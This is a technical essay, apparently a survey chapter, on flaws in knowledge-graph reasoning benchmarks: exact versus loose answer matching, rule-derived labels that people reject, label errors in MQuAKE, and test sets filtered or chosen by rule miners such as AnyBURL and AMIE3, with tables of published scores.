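A correct reply can still fail to match the answer key. WebQSP lists "AUD" as the answer to what the Australian dollar is called, so an evaluator who requires an exact match would reject "Australian dollar". Zhang and colleagues measured how much this matters on KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions they built to avoid the faults they had found. A language model wrote each question together with a formal query, and they kept the question only if the query returned the expected answer from Wikidata. A manual check found that 289 of 300 items were correct.

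GPT-4o's accuracy on this set was 45.3% with exact matching and 54.2% when a smaller model also accepted answers with the same meaning. When GPT-4o received the supporting facts, the scores were 82.5% and 84.9%, so the gap between the two scoring methods shrank from about 9 points to about 2. This is probably because a model given the facts copies the names as the graph spells them. Exact matching therefore exaggerates the benefit of retrieving facts, since part of the gain comes from matching the graph's spelling.

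Loose matching has the opposite problem, because it can accept wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that the published code for RoG and GNN-RAG counts a reply as correct if the right name occurs anywhere in it, so "not Barack Obama" is marked correct when the key is "Barack Obama". BRINK instead splits each reply into a list of answers and compares whole entries. Still, loose matching also showed a clear drop on the incomplete graph, with RoG's hits falling from 69.5% to 63.0% and PoG's from 57.6% to 45.3%.

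### What a drop in score can mean

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *MissDiag* that such a drop combines the effects of at least three things: which evidence is missing, how the system responds to what remains, and how the evaluator matches answers. It therefore doesn't measure reasoning alone, on their account. To separate these effects, they kept the questions and answers of KGQAGen-10k fixed and deleted different kinds of facts from the small graph that comes with each question.

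They tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, each time deleting up to 30% of the facts. Some deletions were random, while others targeted facts that were about the entity named in the question, shared the most common relations, or were close to the answer. The table shows four of the systems. Its last four columns give the drop in F1, in points, and a negative number means the score rose.

| System | F1 with all facts | Random | Near the question's entity | Common relations | Near the answer |
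|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (given the facts directly) | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 |
| GoG | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| NSM (trained on graph questions) | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | −5.2 | 12.1 |
| PoG | 79.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

Deleting facts near the answer lowered every system's score the most. Deleting facts near the question's entity often made little difference, but it raised NSM's score by 24 points, presumably because it removed distractions. An average over all four kinds of deletion would make NSM appear to do better when knowledge is missing. The method of matching answers mattered least. Accepting answers with the same meaning changed the score drops of the four directly prompted language models by about one point at most, and deletions near the answer still caused the largest drops.

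Every triple that BRINK deletes contains the answer, so its deletions are always of the most damaging kind. On Wikidata5m they amount to only 0.16% of the graph, so the percentage of missing facts is a very poor guide to how hard the test is. Wang and colleagues do not guarantee that a question remains answerable after a deletion, so a drop in *MissDiag* may mean only that the answer is no longer in the evidence. BRINK does guarantee a path to the answer, but whether that path is good evidence is an open question.

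A small drop in score is also hard to interpret. G-Retriever scored about the same on BRINK's complete and incomplete graphs because it did poorly on both. Correct answers are ambiguous too. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) studied systems that fill gaps in a graph while answering WebQSP and CWQ questions. Between 95% and 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any filled-in fact that lacked support in text, so a system can invent a fact and still be right for other reasons. An evaluator can't simply discard the unsupported facts, because 76% to 96% of the correctly restored facts had no supporting passage either.

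### Putting the rule into the question

Stating the rule along with the facts can avoid arguments over whether the facts suffice. *RuleBERT* (Saeed, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2021) did this with 161 rules mined from DBpedia, a graph made from Wikipedia. Each item gives some facts and a rule in words, followed by a statement. The label is the probability that the statement is true, which a reasoning program calculates from the rule's confidence. Suppose the rule that two people with a child in common are married has a confidence of 0.7. If Laure and Mike are both parents of Anne, the label for the statement that Laure and Mike are married is 0.7.

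In the terms used for test items, these labels are stipulated. The names and most of the facts are random, and the label is correct by definition as a statement of what the program calculates. It can still be badly wrong about what a sensible person would conclude. For example, one mined rule is that if B is A's child, then A and B are not married. Its confidence is 0.64, so on its own it gives only a 0.64 probability that a parent is not married to their own child. Nobody would infer from this that a third of parents might be married to their children. The number comes from how the miner scores negative rules on an incomplete graph, and copying it into a label gives models a scoring flaw to learn.

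The labels for longer chains have a different weakness. The program treats a statement as false if nothing supports it, and a chain of uncertain rules can lower a probability so far that the label also becomes "false". Two steps with a confidence of 0.7 each are enough if their errors are independent. Saeed and colleagues found that a model not trained on chains of rules had an F1 score of 0.26 on items that needed one rule, but 0.55 on items that needed five. The model labeled any statement that wasn't among the facts as false, which was often the expected label for long chains.

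They acknowledge that mined rules carry the biases of Wikipedia, and suggest using rules that several people have agreed on instead. This would help with the rule about parents but not with the long chains, where the labels go wrong even if every rule is reasonable.

### Conclusions that people reject

Even a rule of logic can produce conclusions that people won't accept. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024) fills hand-written templates for two such rules with countries, capitals, animals, instruments and sports. One rule is "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". From the premises "Anne is in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden" and "Anne is not in Sweden", it follows by this rule that Anne is in Stockholm. Anyone who knows that Stockholm is in Sweden will see that this contradicts the second premise. If "Germany" replaced "Sweden" in both premises, the conclusion would be fine.

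The dataset has 12,800 pairs like this. The expected answer is "no" for the first kind of item and "yes" for the second. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. Seven models from 2024 did well on the ordinary items and much worse on the others. Llama 3 8B had the best paired score, at 61%, while Gemma 2 27B scored 7% despite answering every ordinary item correctly. These scores are too old to describe current models, but they show how a benchmark with labels derived from logic alone could have ranked Gemma first.

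The labels a formal reasoner would assign fail here, so *RULEBREAKERS* replaces them with labels based on earlier psychology experiments, in which most people did not draw such conclusions when they noticed the contradiction. The new labels are also open to dispute, because the right answer depends on the wording of the prompt. Some prompts ask whether the premises "entail" the conclusion or whether it can be "deduced" from them. A logician would say yes, since the rule is valid whatever the words mean. Other prompts ask whether the premises "support" the conclusion, and then "no" is the natural reply. Chan and colleagues averaged their main results over five such wordings with the same expected answers. A model that said yes to "entail" and no to "support" would lose points for a distinction that many careful readers would make.

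CFKGR's items also leave open whether a question is about the rule or about the world. The answer determines whether hesitating over Jack White joining Girls Aloud is a mistake.

### Errors without a doubtful rule

Some labels fail even though the inference behind them is beyond dispute. *MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether a language model updates the answers that depend on a changed fact. If an editor changes the model's record of the British prime minister to Rishi Sunak, the model should also change its answer to the question of who is married to the British prime minister. The expected answer follows from a chain of facts, without a mined rule or a confidence score. Whoever is married to Sunak is married to the prime minister as long as Sunak holds the office.

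Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited and repaired the set in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and found that clerical and procedural mistakes had corrupted as many as 76% of its questions and labels. Chained items are prone to such errors because one item's change can make another item's label wrong. Suppose one item replaces the prime minister, and a second asks where the prime minister was born, with the old prime minister's birthplace as its label. If an evaluator applies both items' changes to the same model, the second label is wrong, although each item was correct by itself.

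The errors also affected which methods looked good. Zhong and colleagues ran nearly all the published editing methods on the repaired set and found that many had relied on quirks of the original. Their own simple method, GWalk, outperformed them without relying on those quirks.

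## Filtering an existing test set by rules

An embedding that fails to infer that Paris would be in Asia if it were in Japan may have failed for either of two reasons. It may not have absorbed the supposition about Japan, or it may never have learned that a place is on the same continent as its country. Zellinger and colleagues needed to tell these apart. Even after some extra training on each supposition, their five embeddings accepted only 17% to 44% of the rules' conclusions in the middle-sized version of CFKGR. So they tested the same kind of inference on ordinary facts, without any suppositions:

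1. They took the rules that AMIE3 had mined from CoDEx-M, the graph behind this version of CFKGR, and applied them to its training facts.
2. They kept a fact from CoDEx-M's test set only if one of the rules derived it.
3. They dropped rules that derived fewer than five test facts.
4. They had each embedding classify the remaining facts as true or false.

The filter left 551 facts from ten rules, and the embeddings accepted 89% to 96% of them. Zellinger and colleagues conclude that the embeddings had learned the rules and probably did badly on CFKGR because they had not adapted enough to the suppositions. Checking first whether the embeddings had learned the rules is sensible, but the 551 facts support this conclusion much better for some rules than for others.

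### Derivable by which rules?

Cao and colleagues filtered the same graph with AnyBURL's rules to make CoDEx-m-infer, which kept 7,050 of the 20,622 validation and test facts (34%). Zellinger and colleagues kept 551 of the 10,311 test facts (5%).

Most of this gap comes from the rules. Cao and colleagues used the nearly 169,000 rules behind InferWiki, which include one-step rules, such as the rule that if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling. The AMIE3 rules cover only chains of relations, and only ten of them passed the five-fact minimum. That minimum tends to exclude rare rules because the test set contains only 5% of the graph's facts. A rule needs roughly 100 correct predictions in the whole graph for us to expect five in the test set. The founder rule, which infers an organization's country from its founder's citizenship, has only 38 and passed by chance.

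*CoDEx* itself reports a third figure: 16.55% of the triples in its middle-sized graph take part in one of the AMIE3 rules. This count isn't limited to conclusions that can be drawn from the training facts, so it measures something slightly different.

With enough rules, almost any fact becomes derivable. Betz and colleagues list 7.4 million AnyBURL rules for CoDEx-M. A rule without conditions, such as "X speaks English", derives every test fact that someone speaks English, without any evidence about that person. A filtered test set is therefore only as meaningful as its rules, and anyone who reports that a third of a test set is "inferable" should also state the miner, the threshold and the permitted forms of rule.

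### The 551 facts

The table shows the percentage of facts each embedding accepted for each rule. Some facts follow from more than one rule, so the counts for the ten rules add up to 604.

| Rule | Facts | RESCAL | TransE | ComplEx | ConvE | TuckER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People speak the official language of their country of citizenship | 416 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 99.3 | 90.1 | 97.8 |
| A film comes from the country of a cast member's citizenship | 87 | 80.5 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
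| People speak the official language of the place where they died | 36 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 100 | 94.4 | 100 |
| People speak the official language of their birthplace | 23 | 100 | 82.6 | 100 | 82.6 | 95.7 |
| Spouses share a citizenship | 15 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| An organization's country is that of its headquarters | 6 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| A film takes place where a cast member died | 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
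| An organization's country is that of its founder's citizenship | 5 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| A place is in the same country as its administrative area | 5 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| A place is on the same continent as its country | 5 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| All 551 facts | 551 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 89.3 | 96.4 |
| Average of the ten rules | | 84.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 90.3 |

The first rule covers 416 of the 551 facts, so the overall score mostly measures how well a model predicts which languages people speak. ComplEx is the best model on that rule and comes second overall, but it comes last when all ten rules count equally.

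That fall depends on very few facts. Ten of ComplEx's 22 errors were on the three rules with five facts each. Those ten errors lowered its overall accuracy by less than 2 points but lowered its average across rules by 20 points. One more correct answer on any of the three rules would have put it above ConvE. Zellinger and colleagues set the five-fact minimum to get sensible estimates for each rule, but five is too few, because a model that gets two out of five right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

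For their purpose, the average across rules is more relevant, because CFKGR creates a similar number of suppositions for most rules. But the row for continents undermines their explanation of the Paris case. TransE and ConvE rejected all five true conclusions of the continent rule, and RESCAL and ComplEx rejected four. If one of these models also rejects "Paris is in Asia", it may not have learned the rule. Their explanation is more plausible for TuckER, which did well on nearly everything.

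An artificial graph can avoid this imbalance. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) builds one around central entities, each with the same number of incoming and outgoing relations. Every pairing of an incoming with an outgoing relation forms a rule, so three of each give nine rules from six basic facts. For some centers, half of the derived facts go into the test set, balanced across the rules. A builder could balance CoDEx-M this way only by discarding facts. With five facts per rule, about 50 of the 551 would remain.

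Even a high score on a large group of facts doesn't prove that a model uses the rule. ComplEx might accept that a French citizen speaks French because of the person's citizenship or birthplace, or because French is a common language in the graph. For comparison, the accuracy and F1 scores in *CoDEx* imply that versions of the same five embeddings accepted 79% to 84% of all true test facts, derivable or not. The 89% to 96% on derivable facts is higher, but some of the difference could be because language facts are easy. A better comparison would be with language facts that no rule derives.

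### Splitting the test set instead

An evaluator can get part of that comparison by keeping the whole test set and sorting it. Meilicke, Fink and colleagues did this in their 2018 paper *Fine-grained Evaluation of Rule- and Embedding-based Systems for Knowledge Graph Completion*. They used three standard datasets: FB15k-237, its predecessor FB15k, and WN18, the predecessor of WN18RR. They mined rules with one or two conditions using RuleN, a forerunner of AnyBURL, and removed those with a confidence below 0.5, which excluded the weak rules that can make almost anything derivable.

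Each test fact gave two questions, one with the subject missing and one with the object missing. For each question, the researchers applied the rules from the most to the least confident until one produced the right answer. The type of that rule became the question's category:

- Symmetry: the relation holds in both directions, as with marriage.
- Equivalence: two relations imply each other, possibly with subject and object swapped, as with "hypernym" and "hyponym" in WordNet.
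- Subsumption: one relation implies another but not the reverse. A capital of a country is a city in it, for example.
- Two-step: the rule combines two facts.
- Uncovered: no remaining rule gives the answer.

The rules covered all but 6% of the questions in WN18 and all but 18.4% in FB15k. In WN18, an equivalence alone was enough to answer 72.5% of the questions. Researchers had been comparing elaborate models on test sets that a short list of simple rules could mostly answer.

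The split also exposed weaknesses that the overall scores had hidden. The table shows results on FB15k for AMIE's rules and three embeddings, HolE, RESCAL and TransE. Each cell gives the percentage of questions with the right answer in first place, then the percentage with it in the top ten.

| Category | Share of questions | AMIE | HolE | RESCAL | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 7.2% | 90.6 / 98.3 | 4.6 / 93.6 | 12.6 / 76.8 | 0.0 / 85.2 |
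| Equivalence | 60% | 76.6 / 96.1 | 48.4 / 81.1 | 30.8 / 63.8 | 3.9 / 89.3 |
| Subsumption | 6.8% | 72.0 / 95.0 | 50.5 / 81.4 | 33.3 / 64.5 | 2.4 / 88.4 |
| Two-step | 7.3% | 45.1 / 73.6 | 17.9 / 43.8 | 28.8 / 54.6 | 1.9 / 66.1 |
| Uncovered | 18.4% | 20.5 / 48.6 | 12.7 / 33.9 | 15.8 / 41.6 | 2.7 / 47.9 |

TransE ranked the right answer in the top ten for 85% of symmetry questions but never ranked it first, so an evaluator who looked only at top-ten scores would have missed the problem. Meilicke and colleagues found that the top-ranked entity was always the one named in the question. For a question about who is married to Anna, that would be Anna herself. This happens because the best TransE can do for a symmetric relation is a shift close to zero, and the entity closest to Anna's position is then Anna.

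On the uncovered questions, the gap between rules and embeddings nearly closed, and TransE's top-ten score was about the same as AMIE's. The two kinds of system also seem to get different questions right. Combining RuleN, AMIE and the three embeddings raised the mean reciprocal rank on FB15k-237, where 86% of the questions are uncovered, from 0.260 for the best single system to 0.326. On WN18, combining them did not improve the results.

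Which questions count as "uncovered" again depends on the rules. On a companion page at the University of Mannheim (2018), the researchers added results for WN18RR, where RuleN clearly beat the other systems even on uncovered questions. Most of its correct answers there came from rules with three conditions, which were not used to define the categories.

FB15k-237 was filtered in the opposite way from test sets that select for derivable facts. To make the test harder, its builders removed every test fact whose two entities were directly linked in the training data. Meilicke and colleagues object that this creates an unrealistic bias. If the question is who murdered John, the answer can't be his wife, brother, boss or anyone else directly linked to him in the training data. But that data may still contain murders by spouses and bosses, so a system that learns this pattern loses points. Ignoring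 all one-step rules raised AMIE's top-ten score on FB15k-237 by roughly 2%.

### CoDEx-M and its derivable part

The most direct test of whether derivable facts are easier would be to score one trained model on both a full test set and its derivable part. Cao and colleagues came close when they compared the CoDEx-M scores reported in *CoDEx* with their own scores on the derivable part, CoDEx-m-infer, which has the same training set.

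| Model | Mean reciprocal rank, all | Mean reciprocal rank, derivable | F1, all | F1, derivable | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, derivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.303 | 0.366 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| ComplEx | 0.337 | 0.252 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 82.4% | 79.8% |
| ConvE | 0.318 | 0.450 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 82.6% | 85.1% |
| TuckER | 0.328 | 0.451 | 81.6 | 84.6 | 82.3% | 80.3% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that every model did better on the derivable part, except ComplEx in the ranking test. They attribute the improvement to removing facts that nobody could infer. For ConvE and TuckER, the increase in mean reciprocal rank is large and probably real.

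ComplEx's scores are more puzzling. If both came from the same model, its mean reciprocal rank would have to be about 0.38 on the facts that no rule derives, higher than on the derivable ones. It seems more likely that a less well-tuned model produced the lower score. Safavi and Koutra found that training settings alone could change a model's score on CoDEx-M's validation data by more than 30 points. The published version of ComplEx also accepted 96% of the AMIE-derived facts when Zellinger and colleagues used it.

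Some of the published ranking scores can't be right either. RotatE reportedly ranked the right answer first on 47.6% of the derivable questions, but its reported mean reciprocal rank is 0.352. Each first-place answer counts as 1 in that average, so it can't be below 0.476. TransE's reported mean reciprocal rank is also too low, since its first-place and top-ten scores imply a value of at least 0.383.

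The classification results don't show that derivable facts are easier to classify. F1 rose for all four models but accuracy fell for three, because the two test sets have different shares of true statements. Half of the statements in CoDEx-M are true, while the published precision and recall imply about 69% for the derivable version. A system that always answered "true" would get an F1 of 67 on CoDEx-M and 82 on the derivable version, where TransE's 83.9 is only about 2 points higher. The published precision and recall also imply that TransE labeled about half of the false statements in the derivable version as true, up from less than a quarter in CoDEx-M.

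A cleaner comparison would be easy to run, since the *CoDEx* repository includes the trained models. It would still be useful because *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion* (2026) uses CoDEx-M, with its original split, as one of five standard benchmarks.

### The missing false conclusions

All 551 facts are true, which is a more basic limitation. A rule's false conclusions are not in the graph, so they can't be in its test set. A system that answered "true" to everything would score 100% on every rule.

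The film rule, for example, makes about 650 predictions about films with a known setting, judging by its support and confidence, and only 87 of them match the graph. The filter can pick only from those 87. All five embeddings accepted the six it picked, but this perfect score doesn't show how they would treat the wrong predictions, which outnumber the right ones by more than six to one. It also doesn't show that the embeddings connect deaths with settings, since they may just rate Los Angeles or New York as a likely setting for any film.

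This problem affects ranking tests less because false conclusions are ranked against the true one. If the official-language rule gives German, French, Italian and Romansh for a Swiss writer who speaks only German, a model has to rank German above the other three to get full marks, but it isn't penalized for ranking Romansh second.

To find out whether a model also accepts the wrong conclusions, a builder could make a companion set from the same rules:

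1. Apply the rules to the training facts and collect the conclusions that appear nowhere in the graph.
2. Have people check these against outside sources. Keep the ones they find to be false, and discard any that are true or uncertain.
3. Pair each false conclusion with a true one from the same rule and, where possible, with the same object. For example, pair a Swiss citizen who doesn't speak German with one who does.
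4. Report separately how many of the true and how many of the false conclusions a model accepts.

In such a pair, the model can't succeed just by knowing that German is a common language, because German is the answer in both items. If one model accepted 95% of the true conclusions and 90% of the false ones, while another accepted 95% and 30%, we could not tell them apart using the 551 facts. Yet the first model applies the rule almost regardless of the person, while the second has other evidence about which languages people speak.

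The first model is clearly worse for someone who wants correct facts. But Zellinger and colleagues wanted to know whether the embeddings had learned the rules, and the false conclusions are stronger evidence of that than the true ones. A model might accept a true conclusion for many reasons, but it often has little reason besides the rule to accept a false one.

Checking the candidates would take the most work, although InferWiki's annotators managed it for about 4,000 conclusions. Some rules would also supply far more candidates than others. The rule about citizenship and official languages has more than 8,000 predictions that conflict with the languages listed in the graph, though many of these may be true. The founder rule has only eight conflicting predictions, so a builder would also have to check its predictions about organizations with no listed country.

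Starting with the 10,311 hard negatives in CoDEx-M's test set would take less work, because the same filter could pick out the ones that the rules derive, with no new labeling. But the sample would be biased against the five embeddings that Zellinger and colleagues tested, since the hard negatives are mistakes made by the same five types of model.

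## Scoring systems that share the benchmark's rules

The hard negatives in *CoDEx* are mistakes made by five embeddings, which puts those embeddings at a disadvantage. Choosing test items with a rule miner instead gives the miner an advantage. Suppose a builder runs AnyBURL, finds the rule that a father's wife is the mother of his child, and tests systems only on facts that follow from rules like this one. If AnyBURL is also one of the systems under test, it will search the training data for the same kind of rule and probably find many of them again. The test also excludes other facts that an embedding could have predicted from more diffuse evidence.

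Systems without explicit rules can benefit too. An embedding may learn the regularity behind a rule, and if the labels come from that rule, the embedding gets credit for the rule's false conclusions as well as its true ones.

### AnyBURL on InferWiki

Cao and colleagues built InferWiki with AnyBURL and then tested AnyBURL on it. The table compares it with the best embedding on each measure.

| Test set | Right answer first: AnyBURL | Right answer first: best embedding | Top ten: AnyBURL | Top ten: best embedding |
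|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferWiki64k | 55.9% | 47.5% (ConvE) | 78.3% | 75.5% (TuckER) |
| InferWiki16k | 71.4% | 67.8% (ConvE) | 89.2% | 88.6% (TuckER) |

Cao and colleagues attribute AnyBURL's lead mainly to its use in building the benchmark, and they warn that its scores may be too high even though they mined the rules on a larger graph. Even so, AnyBURL ranked the right answer first only 56% of the time on InferWiki64k, although every positive item follows from a rule it had found on the larger graph. Some of those rules may be too rare in the training data for AnyBURL to find again, and a rule can also produce wrong answers that rank above the right one.

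The lead also varies greatly by pattern. The next table shows how often each system ranked the right answer first on InferWiki64k when the object was missing. Multihop learns by trial and error to walk through the graph from the entity in the question to an answer.

| Pattern | AnyBURL | ConvE | TuckER | Multihop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 78.2% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 23.1% |
| Inversion | 79.3% | 66.8% | 61.2% | 30.9% |
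| Hierarchy | 78.2% | 85.5% | 85.0% | 34.5% |
| Composition | 68.6% | 60.2% | 62.5% | 24.0% |
| Other | 80.9% | 78.4% | 75.3% | 29.6% |

AnyBURL's rules selected the items for all five patterns, but this is probably not the only reason for its lead. If it were, we would expect AnyBURL to lead on all five, but it was 22 points ahead of the best embedding on symmetry and 7 points behind on hierarchy. Embeddings also did far worse than rules on symmetric questions in FB15k, whose test set was not chosen by a rule miner.

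Mining on a separate graph also leaves one kind of advantage in place, because every item still follows from a rule of a form that AnyBURL can write. Because miners produce only very specific types of rules, Liu and colleagues generated LogInfer's rules more randomly. When they ran AnyBURL on their Freebase benchmarks, it found at least 95% of the symmetry, inversion and hierarchy rules, 34% of the composition rules, and none of the intersection, triangle or diamond rules, which it cannot express.

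### Whether rule systems are better at inference

AnyBURL may also have led on InferWiki because rule systems really are better at inference. Cao and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that inference with rules may matter more than they had thought.

Results on random splits give this explanation some support, since no miner chose those test items. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) reports that, after 100 seconds of mining, AnyBURL ranked the right answer first more often than ConvR, a convolutional embedding, on four of five datasets. It scored 48.5% to ConvR's 44.6% on YAGO3-10, but was slightly behind on FB15k-237, with 25.4% to 25.6%. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), a comparison of many models, also found that AnyBURL outperformed most embeddings. Betz and colleagues, who helped develop AnyBURL, describe it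 as close to the best systems on standard datasets and ahead of them on the two largest.

Some of these results depend on details of the evaluation. According to the University of Mannheim's *AnyBURL* page, the 2020 version learned from the validation data in a way that may not be fair. The next release dropped this technique and had a top-1 score of 24.5% on FB15k-237 instead of 27.3%. The metric can also change which model ranks first. In *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026), TuckER was the best of six models on FB15k-237 under the usual scoring. When the metric gave much less weight to popular facts, the best was pLogicNet, which combines an embedding with logic rules.

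LogInfer is the closest benchmark to InferWiki that was built without a rule miner. Liu and colleagues found no clear advantage for rule miners on complex patterns when systems had to classify statements, but AnyBURL did better in their ranking test. On five of the seven patterns in the Freebase graph, it had a higher mean reciprocal rank than all six systems that don't mine rules. RotatE beat it on the other two, intersection and triangle. On hierarchy, where embeddings had won on InferWiki, AnyBURL scored 56.2% and the best of the six scored 34.5%. AnyBURL can therefore lead on items that it wasn't used to select. But these items also follow from short rules, so they don't test how well a system uses more diffuse evidence.

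Rule systems have done worse on inductive tasks, in which the test graph contains only entities that a system has not seen in training. Anil, Gutierrez-Basulto and colleagues report in *Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion with GNNs and Rules* that rule systems score well below the best graph neural networks, such as NBFNet. They suggest that this is because rule systems leave implausible entities unranked and score each answer by its single most informative path. If so, the weakness is in how these systems turn rules into a ranking, and the rules themselves may be fine.

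### Rebuilding the benchmark with a second miner

A more direct test would be to rebuild InferWiki with AMIE and score the same systems again. If AnyBURL's 8-point lead over ConvE disappeared, the likely explanation would be AnyBURL's role in choosing the original items. If the lead remained, that explanation would be much weaker. Cao and colleagues planned to combine the rules of several miners in their next version. This would make the benchmark fairer, but it would be a weaker test because AnyBURL would still help choose the items.

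A rebuild would also change the training data, since InferWiki's procedure adds the premises of the chosen rules to the training set. CoDEx-M avoids this problem because its training set is fixed. An evaluator could train each system once and sort the test facts by whether AnyBURL's rules, AMIE's rules, both or neither derive them. The facts that only AMIE's rules derive would be the most informative. AnyBURL should have little or no lead on them if its advantage comes from its rules having been used to choose the test items, but it should still lead if rule systems are better at inference.

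Zellinger and colleagues built part of this test when they selected 551 CoDEx-M facts with AMIE3's rules, but they scored only embedding models on them. Most of these facts concern official languages, and AnyBURL's far larger rule set may derive nearly all 551, which would leave few for the comparison. The evaluator would probably need to run AMIE again with looser limits.

Even then, both miners favor short chains of relations, so any remaining lead might only mean that AnyBURL is good at short chains. To check this, people who haven't seen any rules could pick test facts that they can infer from the training data. A few hundred facts would probably be enough to detect a lead of 8 points.

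### A bias from sampling the graph

A rule system can also do well on a benchmark for reasons that have little to do with inference. In *A Simple Baseline for Inductive Knowledge Base Completion*, Meilicke and colleagues trace the biases of inductive benchmarks to how builders sample separate training and test graphs from one larger graph, so these biases do not come from rule mining.

A person's profession stays in the test graph only if the builder's sample includes both the person and the profession. Each sample includes few professions, so those few make up a larger share of the profession facts that remain. "Actor" accounts for 20.7% of the profession facts in FB15k-237, but for 66.2% in one of the test graphs cut from it. A system that ranks professions by how common they are, regardless of the person, has a mean reciprocal rank of 43.2% on the full dataset and 84.8% on that test graph.

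The baseline is AnyBURL restricted to rules with at most one condition. For example, one rule is that any person is an actor (66.2% confidence), and another is that anyone who has won a certain visual effects award is a makeup artist (26.3%). The baseline scores each answer by the most confident rule that produces it and never combines two facts.

Meilicke and colleagues compared the baseline with ULTRA, a graph neural network trained in advance on other graphs, on 27 datasets. By their published scores, the baseline beat ULTRA on ten of them when ULTRA had no further training. It also beat the best earlier system on all but four datasets, which all came from WordNet. The benchmarks therefore give little evidence that ULTRA transfers knowledge about relations to new graphs, although it may do so. A companion page from the University of Mannheim adds results for seven newer datasets that divide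 the graph differently. The baseline's top-ten score was within about 5 points of ULTRA's on six of them and higher on the seventh.

The baseline beat older systems, including NBFNet. This seems to conflict with Anil and colleagues' finding that rule systems do worse. The results probably differ because the baseline counts frequencies in the test graph itself, while rule systems usually apply rules learned from the training graph. The baseline's success is therefore weak evidence that rule systems are better at inference.

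### The rule-only baseline

When a benchmark's labels come from rules, an evaluator can calculate how much credit a system would get for following those rules blindly. A rule-only baseline accepts the facts already in the graph and every conclusion of the benchmark's rules, and rejects everything else. It needs no training, and the evaluator can compute its scores from the label counts.

Zellinger and colleagues count 181 inference items in the part of CFKGR that people labeled again, all with the expected label "likely". People accepted 148 of these conclusions and rejected 33. The rule-only baseline therefore scores 100% under the expected labels and 82% under the human labels. The paper does not report these scores or the others in the table below; they are calculated from its tables. The F1 scores cover all 1,159 items that people labeled again, including the near and far facts and some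 of the negative examples.

| Simple system | Inference items, expected labels | Inference items, human labels | F1, expected labels | F1, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-only baseline | 100% | 82% | 100% | 96.7% |
| Accepts every statement | 100% | 82% | 89.1% | 87.3% |
| Accepts only facts already in the graph | 0% | 18% | 89.2% | 89.3% |

The baseline is guaranteed a perfect score under the expected labels because it uses the same rules as the answer key. A system that agreed with the human majority on every inference item would score only 82% under those labels, so it would rank below a system that always applied every rule, even the film rule.

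With 181 independent items, the margin of error on the 82% would be about 6 points either way, but up to ten items come from the same rule, so the real uncertainty is larger. The set leaves out items without a clear majority for "likely" or "unlikely", which probably makes the rules look better than they are.

The F1 scores hide most of the problem. The 33 rejected conclusions make up less than 3% of all items, so the baseline reaches 96.7% even under human labels, while the best system that Zellinger and colleagues tested reached 90.9%. A system that ignored every supposition would score 89.3%, because most items only test whether it keeps the facts it already had. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can tell good conclusions from bad ones should report accepted and rejected conclusions separately, which would show that the rule-only baseline gets all 148 accepted conclusions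 right and all 33 rejected ones wrong.

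## Having people label the items again

The rule-only baseline scored 82% under human labels, but on only 181 conclusions. Zellinger and colleagues had people judge 306 conclusions, and people accepted 58% of them. The difference comes from which conclusions the researchers kept after the vote. Their earlier choices about sampling, wording and annotators also affected the result, and anyone who re-annotates a benchmark has to make these choices too.

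### Which labels people confirmed

The middle-sized version of CFKGR uses 31 rules, 26 for testing and 5 for tuning models. Zellinger and colleagues took ten suppositions from each rule, five for each of its two conditions, except for one rule that supplied six. For each supposition, people judged five statements: the rule's conclusion, two near facts, one far fact, and a negative example made by swapping the relation in the conclusion. Four to six people judged each of the resulting 1,530 items.

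| Type of item | Items | Expected label | Likely | Unlikely | Unsure | Tied | Agreement with expected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion of a rule | 306 | likely | 178 | 60 | 27 | 41 | 58.2% |
| Near fact | 612 | likely | 585 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 95.6% |
| Far fact | 306 | likely | 305 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 99.7% |
| Conclusion with another relation | 306 | unlikely | 20 | 266 | 3 | 17 | 86.9% |

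The rule-derived label, "conclusion", failed far more often than the others. Agreement was 87% across all 1,530 items, but conclusions made up a fifth of the items and two-thirds of the failures.

The high agreement on near and far facts is not very impressive, because the wording of the question strongly suggests the answer. People judge whether a statement is "still plausible", given that it is true in the real world, so anyone who sees no connection between Joe Frazier's death and the rapper E-40's job will answer "likely". The few near facts that people rejected are more interesting, since they probably include facts that the supposition makes false.

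People also accepted 20 of the statements with a swapped relation, which the procedure had labeled false. Zellinger and colleagues suggest that the rules miss some valid consequences, or that some relations sounded odd when put into words. For example, replacing "continent" with "part of" could turn "Paris is on the continent of Asia" into "Paris is part of Asia", which makes just as much sense.

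### What to sample

Taking ten suppositions from each rule gives every rule about the same weight, which avoids the imbalance in the 551 filtered facts from CoDEx-M, most of which were about languages. But ten conclusions are too few to judge a single rule. If people accept nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for the rule's true acceptance rate runs from about 60% to 98%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either way would take roughly 35 conclusions per rule, or about 1,100 for all 31 rules.

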